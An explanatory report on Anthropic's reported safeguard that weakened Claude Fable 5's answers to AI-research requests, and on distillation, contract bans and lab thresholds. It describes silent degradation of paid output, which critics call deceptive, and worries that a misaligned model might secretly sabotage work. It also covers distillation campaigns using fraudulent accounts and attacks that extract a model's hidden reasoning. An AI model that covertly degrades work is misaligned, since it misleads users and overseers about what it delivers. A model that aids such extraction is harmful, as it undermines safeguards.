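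The more the safeguard weakened the answers, the easier it would be to detect. If it cut the success rate from 90% to 50%, about 20 tasks of each kind would be enough to detect it. Anthropic could not severely weaken Fable and hide it from a determined rival for long. The hidden design would have worked best against people who didn't suspect anything, and many of them would have been ordinary researchers whom the safeguard had flagged by mistake.

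Mowshowitz accepts that visible blocks make evasion easier, but still thinks Anthropic made a serious mistake by hiding the safeguard. It might change only 0.03% of answers, while 3% of requests (his illustrative figure, not a measurement) come from people who worry that it has changed theirs. Any odd answer about machine learning then looks like possible sabotage. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often, because the user at worst gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and knows it.

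### Objections that the notice answered

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, published his objections on launch day in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict biology and cybersecurity, even with filters he found very sensitive. But he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research. Two days later Anthropic did so, and Lambert added a note crediting the company for the quick change.

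Anthropic's own list of risks supports Mowshowitz's choice of the word "misaligned", because it includes the worry that a misaligned Claude might secretly do bad work for other AI developers. The hidden safeguard would have produced much the same result on purpose, a tension Mowshowitz notes. It could also have concealed a real problem with the model. If a laboratory had noticed Fable spoiling its experiments, neither the laboratory nor an outside investigator could easily have told whether the safeguard or the model was the cause. With a visible fallback, unexplained sabotage can again be treated as a warning sign about the model.

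Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a former White House adviser on AI, was more concerned about research. In a post that WinBuzzer reproduces, he called the policy "shockingly hostile" and warned that it could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. Suppose a researcher has Fable write the code for two training methods and compares the results. If the classifier flags only one of the requests, that method gets worse code and may lose the comparison because of that alone. The researcher could then publish a false result without making any mistake. A researcher who is notified can discard the run or use the same model for both methods.

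Hidden interventions can also distort benchmark results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, Anthropic reports a score of 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which probably explains most of the gap. A tester who encountered hidden interventions could have measured a similar gap without being able to count the trials that caused it, and might have concluded that Fable was worse at programming than it is.

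There was also a complaint about money. TensorFeed, an AI news site, calls the silent modification of paid output a trust problem and reports angry reactions from developers. It adds that when a request visibly moved to Opus 4.8 at launch, the customer paid Opus prices for the answer. The hidden safeguard kept the request on Fable, which cost about twice as much as Opus, and the passage in the system card did not mention a discount. For a weakened answer of 20,000 tokens, a customer would presumably have paid Fable's full price of

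20,000 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.00,

although the same amount of text from Opus 4.8 would have cost about 50 cents. The amounts are small for a single answer, but the customer would have paid the higher price for a quality that Anthropic had chosen not to deliver. The fallback corrects this for the answer itself, though customers now pay for some refusals in this category.

### Objections that remain

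Users can tell from a notice that a safeguard has acted, but when there is no notice, they still have to take Anthropic's word that it hasn't made hidden changes to the answer. Lambert wrote in the same note that the reversal did not fully address the broken trust. Goldman reports that Anthropic had faced complaints earlier in the year, when it quietly changed Claude Code and developers found that the tool performed worse.

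On the other hand, Anthropic chose to disclose the hidden safeguard in the system card, which is where critics learned of it. This is some evidence that the company would disclose a similar measure in future, although the strong reaction also gives every developer a reason to disclose less.

Mowshowitz also points out that all AI companies limit their models in ways users can't see. For instance, training discourages sexual or violent content and may unintentionally weaken other abilities. But a limit from training affects every customer in the same way, so a benchmark measures the model that people use. The hidden safeguard would have given different customers different versions of Fable under one name.

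This distinction matters again with Fable 5.2, because users get no notice when the limits Anthropic trained into that model take effect. Anthropic disclosed the limits and they apply to everyone, so they don't distort comparisons between customers. But an engineer who hasn't read about them may still trust the model's advice on kernels too much.

Some critics objected to more than the secrecy. Willison disliked the silent corruption of answers, but he also thought the justification, which refers to self-improving AI, sounded like science fiction. Ball suggested that the policy might interest antitrust enforcers and told his followers that it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Making the fallback visible doesn't resolve the charge of self-interest, because Anthropic still withholds its best model from possible competitors.

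The visible version may be worse for some researchers, because its broader classifier can flag legitimate requests that the hidden one would have missed. Anthropic gave them honest notice when the safeguard was applied, but also interrupted them more often. Ball seems to have found this acceptable, since Mowshowitz reports that Ball considered the remaining restrictions crude but basically necessary.

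### The effect on the model

The revised system card also covers the safeguard's possible effect on Claude. Anthropic studies model welfare, which concerns whether an AI model has interests or experiences that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic treats this question as open, so it writes of "apparent distress" and does not claim that the model feels anything.

Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in copies of Mythos 5 that were already in use, presumably inside the company. These failures led to apparent distress, and Anthropic compares them to "answer thrashing", a problem it had seen in Mythos Preview, in which a model keeps writing an answer other than the one it intended, even after noticing the error. A safeguard that interferes with the model's calculations could plausibly cause this, because the model may still be able to recognize a good answer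 after losing the ability to produce one.

Anthropic then tracked distress while it developed the safeguard, using external markers and probes, which estimate states such as distress from the model's activations. By these measures, Mythos 5 appeared no more distressed with the launched version of the safeguard than without it.

The probe results are harder to interpret if the launched version used steering vectors. A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h. If the safeguard adds αv to the activations, the result becomes

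w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The last term raises or lowers the reading simply because the safeguard has changed the numbers the probe measures. Anthropic doesn't say whether it corrected for this, so the external markers are an important second check. It gives no figures for either measure.

Anthropic also considered whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the design and interviewed them, both manually and with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the company writes that it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later version, in which a less capable model answers flagged requests. That version did not increase apparent distress either.

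This preference is weak evidence about welfare. Anthropic wrote the documents, conducted the interviews and published only a summary. It also trains Claude to be honest, so the model might favour an open safeguard over a hidden one whether or not it has any welfare. According to the system card, Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence from its internal states. The model still has some concerns about the visible version, but Anthropic doesn't describe them. The company doesn't expect to resolve them fully, but says it is working to address them to a degree that Mythos 5 finds acceptable.

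## How does it relate to bans on competing models and on distillation?

Anthropic banned its customers from building competing models before it had software to stop them. The ban was already in its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud platform (Anthropic, 2024), more than two years before Fable 5. The frontier-development safeguard blocks some of the work that these terms prohibit. A separate classifier category, for reasoning extraction, makes it harder to copy Claude through distillation.

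### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies and developers who use Claude through the API. Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training a competing AI model. They also may not resell access, reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else do these things. Anthropic can approve exceptions for training and resale, so a company could in principle get permission to train a competing model. The terms don't cover how to request approval or whether approval would switch off the classifier.

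OpenAI's ban applies to output, meaning anything its models produce. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), for individual users, forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The May 2025 version of its business agreement allows two exceptions. Customers may use output to train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and they may customize OpenAI's own models through its services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still refer to this agreement. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain a similar exception for customizing Claude.

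Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, and from extracting or replicating the models behind it.

The table applies the wording of these clauses literally to four invented cases.

| What the customer does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a rival chatbot on the model's answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
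| Uses code from the model in the training software for a rival chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Uses code from the model in a rival chat app that runs on another company's model | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains a spam filter for its own use on the model's answers | Forbidden only if the filter competes with Anthropic | Allowed | Forbidden only if the filter competes with Google's service |

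OpenAI's ban covers code the model writes, because code is output too. An engineer who puts that code into a rival's training software is using output to develop a competing model. All three bans therefore cover engineering help as well as training on a model's answers. Anthropic's is the broadest because it also covers competing products that aren't models.

None of the clauses mentions a model's size or ability, so a two-person company that trains a small chatbot could breach all three.

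### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest method is to send the teacher many prompts and train the student to predict the answers token by token, as in pretraining.

A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives 60% to "large" and 35% to "big", the student learns that both words fit. An outsider sees only the finished text, where the teacher wrote "large", and so tends to need more examples.

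Written-out reasoning is especially valuable for distillation. A student model learns one result if the teacher model answers a mathematics problem with only "17", but it can learn to produce each step if the teacher also writes 500 tokens of working.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which developers routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

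### The February 2026 accusations

In that post, published on February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
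| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades to reward a model during training without making it imitate Claude's text.

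Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Claude isn't commercially available in China, so the companies used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

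Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies in the industry. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the identification. Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It claims that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but doesn't measure how much their models improved.

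The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea. If each one produced 2,000 tokens of useful text, 16 million would yield

16 × 10⁶ × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens,

or 32 billion. That is about 0.3% of the ten trillion tokens in the earlier example of a pretraining run. It would be far too little to pretrain a large model from scratch, but a great deal for post-training. A developer that distils Claude still needs a pretrained model to start from, and building one takes the kind of infrastructure that the frontier-development safeguard covers.

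On safety, Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer that wants Claude's coding ability doesn't need to copy its refusals. But the developer could add its own safeguards, and the post reports no safety tests of models from the three companies.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusations in Fortune as part of a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Using fake accounts is easier to condemn than training on another model's answers. Critics cited by The Next Web consider Anthropic's position protectionist because the company itself trained Claude on copyrighted text scraped from the internet.

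### One request for each category

A developer might ask Fable to "plan the shortest delivery route for these 40 addresses, and copy your private reasoning word for word into a field called 'trace'." Planning the route is harmless, but the instruction to copy the reasoning may trigger the `reasoning_extraction` category. A competitor could use thousands of replies containing such reasoning to train a student model.

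Another developer asks Claude to write software that keeps a training run going on 10,000 accelerators when some of them fail. This request may trigger `frontier_llm` even if the developer never trains a model on anything Claude wrote.

The API also treats the two refusals differently. An Opus model can answer the request for training software. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for reasoning extraction, probably because another Claude model's reasoning would also be worth copying. The developer has to change the prompt instead.

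That is usually easy for someone with no interest in copying Claude. Developers often ask a model to work through a problem in a "scratchpad" before it answers, since this can improve the result. Such an instruction can trigger the category even in a tool description that the user never sees. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead, or reading the summary of Claude's reasoning available through the API. A summary helps a developer check an answer but leaves out most of the text that a student model would learn from. An engineer who needs training software has no similar substitute, because the subject of the request itself triggers the flag.

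The reasoning-extraction category protects against only some distillation. Most of the distillation exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use, and ordinary answers are good training material for both. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt is a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

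Anthropic has to compare many requests over time to find such patterns. Its Service Specific Terms let it keep and review requests sent to certain designated models, even if it has otherwise promised the customer not to store data.

### Would a court enforce the bans?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. Henderson works on computer science and public policy at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They found that by the end of 2024 no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts. They argue that the cost of a lawsuit doesn't explain this well, because many of these companies are among the largest in the world.

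Much of Henderson and Lemley's argument concerns ownership. A licence normally gives someone permission to use what the licensor owns. They think copyright doesn't protect a model's output and probably doesn't protect its weights, so the developer may have nothing to license. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign the customer whatever rights they have in the output, so each forbids customers to use their own property in certain ways.

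Even without copyright, a contract can restrict a customer, but it binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a competitor trains a model on them, the competitor has broken no promise to Anthropic. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, a doctrine called copyright preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from federal laws on computer hacking and on bypassing copy protection.

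These objections are strongest against bans on distillation, which involves copying. They matter less for bans on engineering help, because an engineer who has Claude write training software deals with Anthropic directly and copies nothing from the model. A ban on such help is more like a toolmaker forbidding customers to use its machines to build rival machines.

That makes competition law more important. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that restrict competition to be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses, because antitrust law and related doctrines may invalidate them. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, also tightly restricts agreements that stop someone from carrying on a lawful business. But when both parties are companies, California courts generally consider a restriction's effect on competition before striking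 it down.

OpenAI and Google have bans similar to Anthropic's, so a new developer that obeyed all three contracts would have to rely on its own engineers, smaller suppliers or models whose weights anyone can download. This weakens the argument Anthropic could make that its ban has little effect because a customer who wants to build a model can use another supplier. Anthropic could also defend the ban as a safety measure, but it would then have to explain why the ban covers small chatbots and ordinary apps. The classifier would be easier to defend on safety grounds because it targets a narrower set of tasks.

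If Anthropic sued over the February accusations, it could win on fake accounts or access from a prohibited region alone, without a ruling on whether it may forbid competition.

Henderson and Lemley would rather legislators than private companies decide which uses of AI to restrict. They want good-faith research and competition to remain possible, and accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse.

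### Enforcement before a dispute

A court can usually act only after someone has broken a contract, and Anthropic's terms would let it award little in damages. The terms exclude damages for lost profits and cap all other damages either side can recover at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. If a customer paid $100,000 in a year and used Claude to build a rival model that cost Anthropic $50 million in sales, Anthropic could recover at most $100,000. It could also ask for a court order to stop the customer, but the customer might have finished the model by then.

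OpenAI's agreement gives it a stronger claim, because a customer that breaks the ban may owe lost profits and the cap on damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

Anthropic can act sooner by suspending an account, which requires only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken the ban. The terms exclude any liability for the customer's losses. Suspension has worked poorly against resellers, who open new accounts. A classifier checks a new account's requests the same way it checked the old one's, and it also covers people who bought access from a reseller and never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

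The classifier also changes who has to bring a case. To enforce the ban, Anthropic would have to show that the customer was building a competitor, and the customer could reply that the ban is invalid. Anthropic doesn't have to prove anything when Fable refuses a request. A customer who thinks the refusal was wrong must try to settle informally for 45 days before going to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. The same cap on damages applies, and Anthropic doesn't promise an error-free service. Few customers would find a claim worthwhile over a lost week of work.

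Some of those customers will not have broken any rule. A student who pretrains a small model to study grammar, for example, complies with the terms but may still trigger the classifier. A judge or arbitrator could ask about the student's purpose, but the classifier can use only the conversation and the files in it.

Anthropic must also give customers 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms. That rule doesn't clearly cover a retrained classifier, which could suddenly start blocking a kind of work without any change to the contract.

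If a court ruled the ban on competing models invalid, Anthropic could probably keep the classifier. To challenge the classifier, a customer would have to argue that withholding the help is itself unlawful. That would be hard to argue in the United States, where competition law generally lets companies decide what they sell and to whom, with some exceptions for monopolists.

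## Do other developers and governments restrict the same thing?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers by contract to build competing models, but a contract doesn't block individual requests as a classifier can. As of December 1, 2026, no equivalent of Anthropic's frontier-development safeguard had been found at another developer. That evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's documents, and companies don't have to disclose everything their filters block. OpenAI measures how much its models speed up AI research, but its published policy uses the result mainly to decide how strongly to protect a model from theft.

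### OpenAI's thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning a model's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold.

A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example), at a pace the company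 could sustain for several months.

The safeguards that OpenAI lists for a model at High differ between the categories:

| Category | Security controls, such as protection of the weights | Safeguards against misuse by customers | Safeguards against a misaligned model inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required | Required for large-scale internal use |
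| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

At Critical, the rule is the same for all three. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI leaves out misuse safeguards for self-improvement because the danger it has in mind is different from the one in biology, where a customer might use the model to make a weapon. For self-improvement, the High level is a warning that research may be starting to accelerate, and that OpenAI needs to invest in safety and security before a model reaches Critical. At Critical, OpenAI fears that new abilities will appear faster than its staff can identify the risks, until people can no longer control the system. That danger does not involve a rival's engineer who wants help with training software.

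Security controls affect other developers by making it harder to steal the weights, which a thief could run without restrictions to speed up their own research. But a rival with a paid account can get much of the same help without stealing the weights, and among OpenAI's published rules, only its contract restricts this.

Anthropic's concern also does not clearly meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Help with a training system causes harm only through a later model, which its developer or a government could still restrict. But OpenAI considers rapid acceleration potentially impossible to remedy because it is hard to track, and someone could argue the same about acceleration at a rival.

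### Astra's High rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's conclusion that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

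Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and alignment checks, which he doubts would be enough when it mattered most. These measures can catch a misbehaving model but don't stop a customer from asking for a pretraining pipeline, and it is unclear whether Astra has another safeguard that does.

The 2025 framework may also not reflect what OpenAI now requires. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models are rated Critical for cybersecurity, but the framework specified no safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI may have changed the requirements for self-improvement as well.

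OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how much help such restrictions could block. The company estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

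OpenAI based these results on its own staff's work, so a rival might see different ones. But the variation points to a weakness of using a single threshold for all of AI research, because a model could greatly speed up one part of frontier training while staying below the threshold overall. Anthropic's classifier targets particular tasks and could, in principle, cover only those where the model helps most.

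OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. It recommends that independent bodies make these decisions, since OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing development. That interest matters most at the Critical threshold, where the 2025 rules would stop the company's work, because a High rating would have much smaller consequences for the company.

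### Anthropic's threshold and its safeguard

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 includes a threshold for automated research. A model meets Anthropic's working definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A step that normally takes 20 weeks would take 10 at Anthropic's threshold and 4 at OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baseline years, but Anthropic's threshold should be reached well before OpenAI's Critical one.

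Anthropic's plans for a model past the threshold mostly concern Anthropic itself. The company would pursue ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It would assess Claude's alignment systematically and try to become better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants. It would publish its findings for review by an outside expert.

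Anthropic also sets out what it thinks every frontier developer should do at this threshold, without promising to meet that standard alone. One recommendation, which comes closer to a limit on customers, is that developers should show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their weights. A developer could follow this recommendation with strict biology and cyber classifiers and still help a customer build a training system, unless it counted that help as a route to catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't mention requests for such help in its recommendations for this threshold.

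The threshold and the frontier-development safeguard are therefore separate. Anthropic applies the threshold by judging what a model can do and then changing its own conduct, while the safeguard applies to individual requests and changes what a customer receives. Anthropic restricts requests on Fable 5 even though it places the model below its threshold. OpenAI has released a model above its High threshold under a framework that lists no such restriction.

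| Instrument | Reported status | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger security |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | Not reported as reached | Halt to development until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold | Judged not reached | More security, internal monitoring and outside review |
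| Anthropic's frontier-development safeguard | Active on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Fallback for flagged customer requests |

Anthropic has considered adding earlier thresholds that would trigger weaker versions of the same measures. The safeguard on Fable 5 isn't one of these weaker versions, because a weaker version of internal logging would mean less logging and wouldn't affect customers.

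One argument in the policy could help justify the safeguard. Anthropic writes that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A measure that slowed the others would reduce this problem without requiring Anthropic to pause. But Anthropic also writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and with the classifier, Anthropic alone makes a related decision about its competitors.

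Anthropic has had some outside review of its threshold judgment. METR examined the February assessment and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. Such a review can help establish what a model can do, but it doesn't test whether blocking customers' requests is useful.

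### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI

As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two thresholds for machine learning research. A model reached the first if its use substantially accelerated AI progress, for instance by doubling its rate. It reached the second if it could fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection of the model's weights at both thresholds, and the stricter level at the second.

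Amazon's February 2025 framework also had a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would reach if it could replace human researchers and develop dangerous frontier models by itself. Meta's and xAI's frameworks from that year had no such threshold. Meta focused on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI focused on malicious use and loss of control.

All four documents predate the companies' current models, so they don't establish which thresholds apply now or whether any model has reached them. But they show that major developers disagreed in 2025 about whether the ability to speed up AI research needed a threshold.

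### OpenAI's restriction on copying

OpenAI's closest documented restriction concerns distillation. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, classifiers, API protections and investigations of coordinated campaigns. The company says this combination now more closely resembles its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI worries that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It adds that a student model trained on harmless outputs, such as ordinary coding and defensive security work, could still learn skills that are useful to an attacker. OpenAI is studying how much more cyber ability a student model gains when it learns from the original model's exact reasoning as well as from what users normally see.

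The company also tested how well it protects that reasoning. Automated attackers tried to recover what a model had written privately while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was internal, so outsiders may find attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers didn't try.

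OpenAI therefore accepts that harm through another developer's model can justify a restriction. But the safeguards it describes are aimed at copying, not at requests for engineering help. OpenAI may find it easier to justify restricting copying, because distillation transfers an ability directly, whereas an engineer who gets help with training software still has to find the data, pay for the computing power and train the model.

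### The US directive of June 2026

The US government briefly restricted Fable 5 much more severely than Anthropic had. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular items. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export Fable or Mythos models or transfer them to any foreign person. The law firm calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to both AI models and access to them.

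Fortune (2026) reports that the letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees who weren't citizens. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

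The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the letter cited "national security authorities". That phrase identifies a legal basis but not a particular danger, so we can't tell from it whether the government's concerns included help with AI development.

The directive lasted 18 days. Commerce authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown, and ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

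The directive restricts users by nationality, while Anthropic's safeguard restricts requests for help with frontier model development. Under the directive, a Canadian in Ohio could not use Fable to draft an email, but an American at a rival laboratory could legally ask it to design a training system. The safeguard allows the email and is meant to block the request for a training system. A government that wanted to keep Claude from speeding up foreign AI developers could choose either approach, but a nationality rule also blocks people who have nothing to do with AI development.

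### Laws and proposals

The main American, European and Chinese rules considered here regulate dangerous models or harmful uses, and none classifies help with AI development as misuse in itself.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk tiers cover the same four risks that developers must always assess under the EU code: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the traits to consider when looking for sources of risk, but this concerns what the model can do, much like OpenAI's own threshold.

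California's law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A customer's use of a model to write training software fits none of these categories, though the model they build could later cause such an incident.

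The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the developer of that later model. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the earlier example, is six times that threshold. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, whether or not another company's AI helped to build it. This is a more direct response to weak safeguards than refusing engineering help, but it works only where the law applies and regulators can enforce it.

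China's 2023 rules for generative AI services focus on illegal content, training data and users' rights. They also encourage domestic work on algorithms, chips and supporting software, including some work that Anthropic restricts. The country has added other AI rules since then, so the 2023 rules alone don't show China's current position.

The Next Web reports that in April 2026 the White House described Chinese developers' campaigns to distill American models as industrial-scale theft. That complaint is about copying and doesn't amount to a rule against providing engineering help.

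Some recent proposals would affect AI research more directly. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argues that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could then see how fast research was accelerating, but customers' access wouldn't change. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before models pass successive thresholds. It wants the standards to minimize misuse by third parties, but doesn't propose banning help with building models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that OpenAI didn't specify how to enforce the limits.

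According to EconoTimes, California nonprofits have sued companies from five developer groups, asking a court to bar them from developing or deploying more capable AI systems. The nonprofits also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. If granted, this second request would limit the developers' own use of AI for frontier research, which Anthropic's safeguard does not restrict. It might not affect a customer's engineer who used Claude as an assistant but made the research decisions themselves.

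## Does the restriction slow anyone down?

Anthropic seems to be the only company that blocks requests for help with frontier model development, so an engineer whom Fable refuses can take the same request elsewhere. How much the restriction slows the engineer therefore depends on how much worse the best substitute is than Fable. The delay ranges from a few minutes, if another model does the job equally well, to all the time Fable would have saved, if nothing else can do it.

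Developers whose requests are flagged can still use the Opus model that answers instead, models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download and run) and human engineers. A large AI company also has its own models, possibly including some it hasn't released. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of these options on a real frontier training project, so any estimate of the slowdown has to rely on rougher evidence.

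### Fable against Opus

The closest comparison comes from Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The tested model receives working training code, rewrites it, times the result and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, which answered flagged requests at the time, made the training 32.64 times faster on average, compared with roughly 70 times for Mythos 5.

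Fable's twofold advantage in the average probably overstates what an engineer loses by using Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.7 averaged 50.67, and the best attempts by Opus 4.8 came close to the best by Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 typically made one round of further improvements, rated the result sufficient and stopped. An engineer could tell it to keep going, and could run it twice for the price of one Fable attempt, since it cost about half as much.

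The figures also depend heavily on the test's set-up. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used machines with different processors, so it repeated the test on a single configuration. Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.42 to 60.81, although the model had not changed. The new scores can be compared fairly across models, but they mean little on their own.

The speed-up figures also describe how fast the finished code runs, not how fast an engineer works. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. For example, if a training system already gets 40% of its chips' theoretical speed, using the same chips better could make it at most 2.5 times faster, however good the model is.

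Anthropic's other research tasks show the same pattern. The system card compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7 on these tasks but gives no results for Opus 4.8.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the training of a small language model (average) | 69.61× | 50.67× |
| Speed up a kernel (best result) | 430.93× | 371.75× |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.51 | 4.78 |
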